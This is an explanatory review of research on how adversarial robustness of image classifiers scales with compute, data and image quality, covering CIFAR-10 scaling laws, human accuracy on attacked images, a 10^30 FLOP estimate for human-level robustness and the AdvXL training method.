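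The formula implied that the previous record model, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, was too large for its compute budget. That model has 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Because WideResNet-82-8 has only 79 million parameters, Bartoldson and colleagues could train it on more than three times as many images with the same compute. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, with 93.11% clean accuracy, and needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. The formula predicted a 0.4-point advantage for the smaller model, and the measured advantage was 0.9 points. Another of the group's models, trained only on synthetic images, scored 71.7%, so beating the record required neither the smaller network nor real photographs.

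These differences are small because the loss changes slowly around the best split. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, since it needs a little over twice as many images. A developer who plans to run the network often would usually accept that increase. The record WideResNet-94-16 was larger than the 240 million parameters that the formula recommends for its compute, but the predicted penalty was less than a tenth of a point.

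The recommendation depends on having good images. In a simpler analysis, the group found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute and looked at how network size grew across those runs. With the lowest-quality images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.27. With PFGM++ images, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43. When images are poor, the network gains little from extra ones, so more of the compute should go into making the network larger.

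### Why only one of the laws has a ceiling

The power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted has a positive exponent, so it has no upper limit and eventually predicts an accuracy above 100%. That would take about 10^22 times the compute of their best run, so the flaw has no practical effect, but it does mean that the formula could never have revealed a ceiling. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues includes an irreducible loss, E. The fitted value of E was 0.48, even though the fit allowed values near zero. This is some evidence for a limit, but it is indirect because no run came near that limit.

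Where the two laws overlap, they differ less than their shapes suggest. In the table above, the formula with a ceiling multiplies accuracy by 1.025 from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOPs, almost the same as the power law's 1.023. The formula with a ceiling rises faster than the power law below that range and more slowly above it. With runs at the sizes fitted so far, it would be hard to determine whether accuracy keeps rising slowly without limit or levels off at 84%.

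Bartoldson and colleagues' own data make the same point. They fitted three kinds of formula to largely the same runs. One is the main formula. The simplest is a plain power law through the lowest losses at each level of compute, with no floor. The most complex replaces the data term with

$$\left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \times \text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta},$$

where Q and κ are two more constants. Here poor image quality acts as a bottleneck, because the term containing FID stays the same however large D becomes. This version fits all seven image sources at once, including the crudest. The table gives what each formula predicts for PFGM++ images at 10^25 FLOPs, with the same straight line to convert loss into accuracy.

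| Formula | Loss at 10^25 FLOPs | Accuracy at 10^25 FLOPs | Limit with perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.50 | 88% | None |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% | 90% |
| Formula with a quality bottleneck | 0.63 | 79% | 87% |

At this budget, the plain power law already predicts accuracy above the limit of about 83% that the main formula sets for PFGM++ images. The formula with the bottleneck sets a lower limit. With its fitted constants, the bottleneck restricts accuracy more than the shortage of images does once there are about a billion images, and accuracy then levels off at about 79% regardless of compute. The main formula and the bottleneck formula differ by less than a point for the record WideResNet-94-16, so the 5-point gap between their limits comes entirely from extrapolating beyond the data.

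All three scaling laws imply that the earlier record model was too large for its dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues regard them as supporting similar conclusions. However, the laws' predictions differ by 9 points at 10^25 FLOPs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns more generally that the form of a scaling law may be an artifact of a fit with too many constraints.

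### How far the fit can be trusted

The group excluded every run that combined fewer than 100 million parameters with more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because small networks did worse on large, good datasets than the formula predicts. This removed 12 of the 40 runs on DG images, which determine the main constants. Refitting with the excluded runs makes little difference. E rises from 0.48 to 0.49 and the limit for perfect images falls from 89.8% to 89.0%, while the limit at an FID of 1.65 stays the same. The 79-million-parameter model that beat the old record also meets the exclusion criteria, but it did slightly better than the formula predicts.

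The conversion from loss to accuracy is less reliable. The straight line fits closely (R² = 0.98), but judging by the formula, it was fitted to models with robust accuracies of roughly 56% to 71%, far below the 90% limit. The line reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34. If the true relationship bends anywhere between 71% and 90%, the limit changes, even if E is exactly right.

A minimum loss above zero also doesn't have to mean that accuracy has a limit below 100%. The networks were trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class at 0.91 instead of 1. A network that hits this target has an ordinary cross-entropy loss of about 0.09 even on an image that it classifies correctly under every attack. The TRADES loss also penalises any change in the output probabilities, including changes too small to alter the label. Some of the 0.48 may therefore not come from misclassified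 images. The best support for an accuracy limit near 90% is a small test, separate from the fit, in which people averaged a similar figure on attacked images.

The formula also breaks down for datasets smaller than those used to fit it. Below about 2 million images, it predicts a higher loss for perfect images than for images with an FID of 1.65, because perfect images have a larger B'. Better images should never lead to a higher loss than worse ones, but the smallest dataset in the fit had 5 million images, so nothing in the data prevented this error.

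The formula was fitted only to WideResNets trained with one loss function on one dataset. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2, which reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, gives some idea of how much the architecture matters. For a WideResNet of the same size trained on 500 million different images of similar quality, the formula predicts about 73% under PGD, a weaker test. The transformer scored about 2 points higher, although most of the 500 million images it processed were repeats. A new architecture can therefore change the formula's constants enough to match the gain from several times the compute, though 74.97% is well below all of the predicted ceilings.

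### What other scaling studies add

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted formulas with and without an accuracy ceiling to small CLIP-style models, then used them to predict the accuracy of larger ones on unmodified ImageNet pictures. The formula with a ceiling made smaller errors but still underestimated the larger CLIP models. It predicted 77.3% for the largest, which reached 78.4%, and two others scored above the 95% confidence interval. Adding more training runs to the fit roughly halved the error. If robust accuracy behaves similarly, it is reasonable to expect a ceiling, but the estimated ceiling may rise as larger runs are added.

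Some scaling curves bend in ways that smaller runs don't predict. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly at "breaks", and applies it to many tasks, including results from Xie and Yuille's adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In one experiment, a network learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The formula could predict the later results only when the fit included runs past this break, with at least 720 examples. Likewise, a fit to CIFAR-10 runs can't rule out that robustness will improve faster or slower at untested scales.

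In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured how the amount of training data affects robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does, measured by Euclidean length. This makes it possible to prove that no perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 changes the label. They trained on subsets of different sizes, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep compute the same.

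Across the three datasets, guaranteed accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near chance with very little data, then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and flattened again near its maximum. CIFAR-10 lies on the steep part of the curve, so it gained about 5 points per doubling of the data. More compute on the same data helped much less, and its effect levelled off. Convolutional networks and much simpler fully connected ones reached similar results when trained for long enough.

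For comparison, doubling the data from 5 million to 10 million images adds about 2.4 points in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, and doubling it from 500 million to 1 billion adds about 0.8. The two studies use different norms and different kinds of test, so their numbers shouldn't be combined into one curve. But the shrinking gains per doubling are consistent with the upper part of an S-curve.

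Prach and Lampert also give a theoretical reason why the gains might be so slow. They construct a task in which each example has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, but the sign of the tiny one always reveals it, which makes ordinary classification easy. An attacker can set the tiny coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to predict the label from the large ones. With 16 large coordinates there are 65,536 patterns, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. On the rest, any algorithm can only guess, which keeps its robust accuracy below 51%. Each further coordinate doubles the number of patterns, so the data needed grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues it grew only as the square root of the dimension.

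CIFAR-10 has something like the tiny coordinate, although real images are not arbitrary in this way. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 of 3,072 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation could erase much of that faint signal, so a robust network can't rely on it. The same experiments are also evidence against the idea that robust networks simply lack capacity, since 1-Lipschitz networks could fit CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly with a robustness guarantee but failed on new images.

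Zimmerli and colleagues' formulas for colour shifts, masks and corruptions are the closest thing to a scaling law on ImageNet. Like the power law for accuracy, they have no built-in limit. The line for model size alone reaches an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the largest model tested, and goes negative after that. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so it is unclear whether the same trend holds for those attacks.

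*LipNeXt* (2026) extends 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters on ImageNet and improves on earlier guaranteed accuracy by 8 points at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 3 points at 36/255. In separate tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, guaranteed accuracy improved with both depth and width, but these trends cover a few configurations and come without a fitted formula or an estimated limit. For adversarial training, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) went up to a billion parameters and more than a billion images, well beyond the range of either CIFAR-10 law.

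## Can people classify the attacked images?

People can classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images. In a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, three people averaged an estimated 90% accuracy on images attacked at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, and at least a third of their errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. The other errors are a problem for the benchmark, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes what an image shows. If an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog to everyone, the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer.

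### Invalid adversarial images

The record WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, and labelled the clean version of each image after the attacked one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions. The people got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right on average (64%), and GPT-4 got 1,160 (44%).

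Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if a person can no longer recognise its labelled class. Because raters sometimes guess correctly by luck, an image counted as valid only if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In these images, the attack had added features of another class, such as a bird or a deer. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

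The weaker attacks used in training can have the same effect. Ten steps of PGD turned one picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, so adversarial training may be training networks on some labels that people would reject. The group gives examples but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### How far to trust the 90% estimate

The estimate assumes that people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding the 1,675 other images that people labelled correctly on average gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. If people missed 2% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to 89.0%.

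People would have made some of these errors without an attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. They therefore got about 89% of the clean versions right if the drop is in percentage points, or about 85% if it is relative. At those rates, they would have missed roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images without an attack. That accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of human error and leaves about 6 points for the attack. The images were hard even when clean, since the network's clean accuracy was 93.68% and it had therefore misclassified about 630 of them before the attack.

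The count of 727 has the same weakness. The rule is based only on answers to the attacked version, so a picture that was too blurry to recognise even before the attack also counts as invalid.

A larger problem is that the perturbations were computed to fool the network, which made the test much easier for people. GPT-4 also had this advantage. With the same assumption about the other 7,371 images, its accuracy would be 85.31%, more than 11 points above the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust, since the attack never used its gradients. Nobody can compute gradients through a person, but an attack that did might push human accuracy well below 90%.

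The estimate also comes from only three raters, who knew the dataset and knew that the images had been attacked. The group has put some of the images in an online quiz so that others can add to the estimate.

Human accuracy is close to the limit of about 90% implied by the fitted irreducible loss. The match is weak evidence, because the fitted limit applies to networks under attacks aimed at them, while the people classified images made to fool a model.

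The study supports a narrower conclusion, that a classifier that classified images exactly as these raters do could reach a robust accuracy of at most about 90%. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so this classifier would fail on the roughly 950 images that an average rater missed. A network that relies on different features than people do might score higher, because an attacked image of a horse that looks like a dog to people may still contain traces of the horse that the network could use.

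### Rescoring without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This leaves 9,273 images.

| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Both scores rise by about 6 points, so the gap between the network and people hardly changes. Invalid images help explain why a score of 100% isn't achievable, but not why the network scores lower than people.

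The new scores also depend on which model the attack targeted. That model misclassified all 727 images, so removing them could only raise its score. Attacks on another model would produce different perturbations, some of which might leave the same pictures recognisable. Rescoring a leaderboard fairly would require new human labels for the images attacked against each model.

### Perturbations made with ordinary networks

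Whether an attack has fooled a person or changed the image's true class is partly a matter of definition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image. They could separate the two cases by limiting viewing time, because if people recognise the original class when they look for longer, the attack fooled them during the brief viewing and did not change the class.

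The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupt visual processing, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten convolutional networks at once, with ε = 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but meant it no longer matched the picture.

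People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another of Elsayed and colleagues' conditions, the picture showed neither of the two classes people could choose from. People chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the picture.

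With unlimited time, people generally saw the original class. The perturbation may still have some effect, since in an untimed cat-or-dog test, Veerabadran and colleagues measured error rates of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

They also tested smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, in three experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two differently perturbed copies of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class, with no time limit. In one experiment the class was unrelated to the picture, so participants might have to choose which of two copies of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, people chose the copy expected from the attack more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

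The perturbations can influence people's choice between similar copies of a picture, but they rarely change what people think a picture shows. At ε = 2/255, people in the experiment with unrelated classes chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

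Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks agree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could reliably predict the labels machines give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

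### Perturbations made with robust networks

Attacks on robust networks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions. They then showed 119 people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

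At an ℓ2 budget of 30, images made with a network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Images made with the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that the effect does not depend on people seeing the images only briefly.

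A likely reason is that a faint pattern that means nothing to people can fool an ordinary network, while an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use. However, images made with a network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those made with the network trained at 3, so more robustness training did not always strengthen the effect.

These perturbations are much larger than the ones in standard ImageNet tests. An ℓ2 budget of 30 can change every value in a 224-by-224 image by about 20/255, while changing every value by the usual 4/255 takes a budget of only 6.1. Targeted attacks first passed a 10% success rate on people at a budget of about 9. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ImageNet's usual budget produces many invalid images, but it makes the CIFAR-10 result more plausible and suggests that invalid images could become more common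 as the attacked networks become more robust.

People were still harder to fool than the networks. The perturbation had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as a second robust network that the attack had not targeted.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied smaller perturbation budgets by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. They attacked a network model of these sites, showed the monkey the resulting images, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. They repeated this over six days, and the attacks became steadily more effective.

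To compare neurons with artificial units, the group divided each one's change under attack by its normal variation across clean images. The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

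With a budget of just over 2.5, an attack could make a neural site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At a budget of 1, people judging whether an image had been altered were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But sensitive neurons don't necessarily make recognition fragile. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors by combining many neurons, or that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume.

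### Do robust networks see as people do?

Two 2026 papers suggest that robust networks remain far from human vision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%.

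They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, d is 2.

The dimension d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class. Across 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. CLIP's manifolds had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, even for a prompt of random letters.

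The group argues that adversarial examples exist because a set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small step can reach it. In their simplified model, each dimension that the set does not fill adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

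The method itself partly produces the correlation. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave more structure in the samples. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses photographs from a dataset rather than the full range of images that people would accept as, for example, a cat.

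In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers, with 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might label an image a golden retriever and the other a race car. The search used an image generator, BigGAN, which kept the images object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, giving ten judgements for each of 1,008 images.

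Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it. The majority choice among the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, since every choice agrees with one of the two networks and contradicts the other. The design did not require all four networks to score alike, as they did. In simulations where one network matched human vision, that network scored about 86%.

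Seventeen other robust models, which weren't used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. Their classifications matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. This doesn't contradict the models' robustness scores, because the images lie outside the small neighbourhoods around photographs that adversarial training covers. It also doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people, because Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models.

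Among the 17 models, neither parameter count nor accuracy on clean or attacked images correlated significantly with agreement with people. With so few models, only a strong correlation would have been significant.

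## How much compute would human-level robustness take?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a classifier would need about 10^30 training FLOPs to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 images, roughly 700 million times the compute used to train their record model. This extrapolation depends heavily on the formula and on the human score used as the target. Modest changes to either can give anything from less than 10^26 FLOPs to no finite amount.

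### From operations to years

The group estimates that 10^30 FLOPs would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 or AMD MI300 data-centre chips. That is 75 million chip-years, or 2.4 × 10^15 chip-seconds, so each chip would have to do about 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second.

The conversion is about right, if a little optimistic. Nvidia's published peak for the H100 is about 4.95 × 10^14 operations per second in TF32, the number format that the group assumed. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for matrices in which half the entries are zero.) At that speed the job would take about 2,600 years, so finishing in 3,000 would require running at 85% of the peak. Large training runs usually reach less than half of the peak, which would raise the time to more than 5,000 years. Newer chips and less precise number formats would shorten it.

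### Rebuilding the curve

The estimate assumes an unlimited supply of perfect training images, with an FID of 0. With the best images the group had, its main formula levels off at about 84% however much compute is added, below the human estimate of 90.46%.

The values in the table below are reconstructed from the published constants and do not appear in Bartoldson and colleagues' paper. The calculation sets FID to 0, splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and images, and converts loss to accuracy with the group's linear formula.

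| Training FLOPs | Parameters | Images | Predicted robust accuracy (PGD) | Points below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 110 million | 1.1 billion | 77.8% | 12.0 |
| 10^24 | 3.3 billion | 39 billion | 84.4% | 5.3 |
| 10^27 | 97 billion | 1.3 trillion | 87.4% | 2.4 |
| 10^30 | 2.8 trillion | 45 trillion | 88.7% | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 89.8% | 0 |

Each thousandfold increase in compute divides the remaining gap by about 2.25. This follows from the two fitted exponents. At the best split, the part of the loss that scale can remove is proportional to

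$$\text{FLOPs}^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = \text{FLOPs}^{-0.117},$$

and 1,000^0.117 is about 2.25. The first thousandfold increase in the table adds 6.6 points of accuracy and the last adds 1.3.

The bottom row is a problem for the estimate because a network would need a loss of 0.471 to score 90.46%, and the formula's irreducible loss is 0.48, so the curve never reaches that score. Rounding doesn't explain the mismatch, since even 0.475 would be too high. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a plot for their figure of 10^30, not a calculation, so it probably marks the region where the curve has come close to the human line, though it is still 1.7 points below it.

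### How unstable the answer is

Because the curve is so flat, a small vertical shift greatly changes the compute at which it reaches the target. The next table, also calculated from the published constants, shows how the estimate changes with the target, the irreducible loss and the type of formula.

| Formula | Target accuracy | Training FLOPs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula, perfect images | 90.46% | No amount is enough |
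| Main formula, perfect images | 89% | 10^31 |
| Main formula, perfect images | 88% | 10^28 |
| Main formula, perfect images | 85% | 3 × 10^24 |
| Same, irreducible loss lowered to 0.46 | 90.46% | 10^31 |
| Same, irreducible loss lowered to 0.45 | 90.46% | 4 × 10^28 |
| Same, irreducible loss lowered to 0.44 | 90.46% | 10^27 |
| Formula with a quality bottleneck, perfect images | 90.46% | No amount is enough |
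| Plain power law, PFGM++ images | 90.46% | Just under 10^26 |

The estimate of human robustness is uncertain by a few percentage points, and an attack designed to fool people might lower it further. Reaching 85% would take less compute than several existing language models took to train, but only with perfect images.

The rows with a lower irreducible loss change only that constant. A proper refit would change the other constants too, so these rows test the answer's sensitivity to irreducible loss and aren't alternative estimates. Bartoldson and colleagues published one refit, which restores the 12 runs they had excluded. Under that refit, reaching 88.7% takes about 10^34 FLOPs, roughly ten thousand times the 10^30 that the main fit gives.

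The plain power law gives by far the lowest compute estimate because it has no minimum loss. It predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, falling by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. Lowering the loss another 6%, to 0.471, would therefore take a little less than ten times as much compute. The power law is also the only one of the group's three formulas that predicts human-level robustness is reachable with existing images, because it doesn't account for any limit that image quality might set.

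The power law from Debenedetti and colleagues gives even wilder estimates. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% means multiplying it by 1.5, which takes 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times the compute if the exponent is exactly 0.01. Their largest runs used around 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the total is about 10^37 FLOPs. An exponent of 0.015, about the largest that rounds to 0.01, lowers the total to about 2 × 10^31.

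If we start from the later record of 73.71% instead, an exponent of 0.01 puts 90% accuracy at about 7 × 10^29 FLOPs. The closeness of this figure to the 10^30 estimate is a coincidence. From the same starting point, exponents of 0.015 and 0.005 give about 10^27 and 3 × 10^38 FLOPs.

The 10^30 figure is still a fair reading of the main formula, but the exponent 30 gives little information. The evidence better supports the local claim that past about 80%, even with perfect images, each further percentage point takes several times as much compute as the one before.

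### Compared with the largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The CIFAR-10 estimate is 2,000 times that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which may have narrowed the ratio to about 1,000. Many leading models take much less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOPs each.

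Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. If that growth continues, a thousandfold increase would take four or five years, and a training run of 10^30 FLOPs would arrive around 2030 or 2031.

Growth may well slow before then. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest runs grew only that fast, the thousandfold increase would take almost six years.

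The cost would still be absurd for sorting pictures 32 pixels wide into ten classes. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the speed per chip that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, the computation would take 107 years there. Running the data centre at full power for that long would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours and cost more than $120 billion at the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour that Debenedetti and colleagues used in their cost estimates.

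### What would lower the figure

The most obvious way to reduce the compute is to use simpler attacks during training, since the attack takes most of the computation in each training step. But even an attack that took no compute would reduce the total only 4.5-fold, from 10^30 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs. Using the saved compute for a longer run at that scale would add less than 0.2 points of accuracy. Doing most of the training on smaller images with weaker attacks, then finishing at full strength, can save more, but even a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 10^28 FLOPs.

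A steeper curve would matter far more. If a new architecture or training method started from the same 77.8% at 10^21 FLOPs, but its removable loss then shrank with an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.117, it would reach 88.7% at about 10^28 FLOPs. With an exponent of 0.2, it would need only about 2 × 10^26 FLOPs. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer scored about 2 points above the WideResNet formula's prediction, but one model can't show whether transformers improve faster with scale or just start from a higher level. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing transformers on ImageNet next.

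The 10^30 estimate already assumes perfect images, so better data can't lower it but could make it apply to a real training run. In the main formula, reaching 88.7% requires an FID below about 0.2, even with unlimited compute. The group's best generator has an FID of 1.65, and an FID of 0.5 would cap accuracy at about 87.4%. These figures are rough because they extrapolate beyond the range of image quality used to fit the formula, but they suggest that the generator is a more urgent limit than the number of chips.

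Human-level robustness would still take a very large amount of compute if invalid images were removed from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans correctly classify 96.46% of the 9,273 valid images, or 8,945 images. If networks get none of the 727 invalid images right, matching that count means scoring 89.4% on the original benchmark, just below the formula's limit of 89.8%. The formula therefore gives a finite compute estimate of about 10^34 FLOPs.

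### Later work

No later study appears to have redone the 10^30 estimate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) interprets the two CIFAR-10 scaling studies as showing that scale alone is not a full solution, at least in vision, and then examines whether language models behave differently. Other work, such as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), uses extra computation when a model is run instead of when it is trained. That would change the question of how much compute is needed, because the training curve leaves out computation used after training.

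The sharpest contrast comes from text, where *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models, and measured the compute needed to push an attack's success rate below 10%. The attack ran for 128 iterations, using gradients to search for changes to the text that would fool the classifier. All 16 runs reached the target. The compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining compute grew faster, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

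Text classifiers can thus reach a fixed robustness target with a tiny fraction of the compute used to pretrain them, and that fraction falls as models grow. But the target is much easier than CIFAR-10's. A spam filter has two classes instead of ten and starts from a pretrained model, and an attack that stops searching after 128 iterations may miss changes that a longer search would find.

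## What happens with a billion parameters and a billion images?

On ImageNet, robust accuracy has kept rising up to the largest adversarial training runs so far, provided that the dataset grew with the model. A vision transformer with a billion parameters, pretrained on more than a billion web images, keeps 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, up from the previous record of 59.6%. The model comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz introduced AdvXL, a training procedure that uses less compute.

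### How AdvXL saves compute

AdvXL splits adversarial training into two stages. In the long first stage, the model trains on small images against attacks of one or two steps. In the short second stage, it trains on full-size images against three-step attacks.

Small images take less compute because a ViT's computation depends on the number of patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 196 patches and a 112-pixel image has 49, so the smaller image takes about a quarter of the computation. The group also tried keeping the images at full size and hiding most of the patches. The table gives results for each option with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet after the second stage, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255.

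| Images in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block of patches kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

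Shrinking images probably works better than hiding patches because the whole object stays visible. The group chose 112 pixels, which lowers robust accuracy by 2 points.

Using a weaker attack in the first stage barely changed robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three PGD steps. The one-step version also had the highest clean accuracy. The number of steps did matter in the second stage, where one step gave 50.6% robust accuracy and three gave 52.5%.

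The short second stage raised the robust accuracy of the model pretrained on 112-pixel images from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using the same compute for a longer first stage gave much worse results. One-step training is therefore good enough for most of a run if training on stronger attacks follows, even though it left Kurakin and colleagues' networks almost defenceless against attacks that take many small steps.

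### Captions in place of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the usual training loss does not apply. AdvXL uses the text encoder of an existing CLIP-style model to turn each caption into a target vector. It freezes this encoder and trains only the image encoder to map each image to a vector close to its caption's.

For a batch of images and captions, let u_i be the vector for image i and v_i the vector for its caption, both scaled to length 1. The model's probability of matching image i with the right caption is

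$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where τ is a constant that the model learns. The loss averages −ln p_i over the batch, together with the same quantity for matching captions to images. Adversarial training then works as before, with this loss in place of the usual one.

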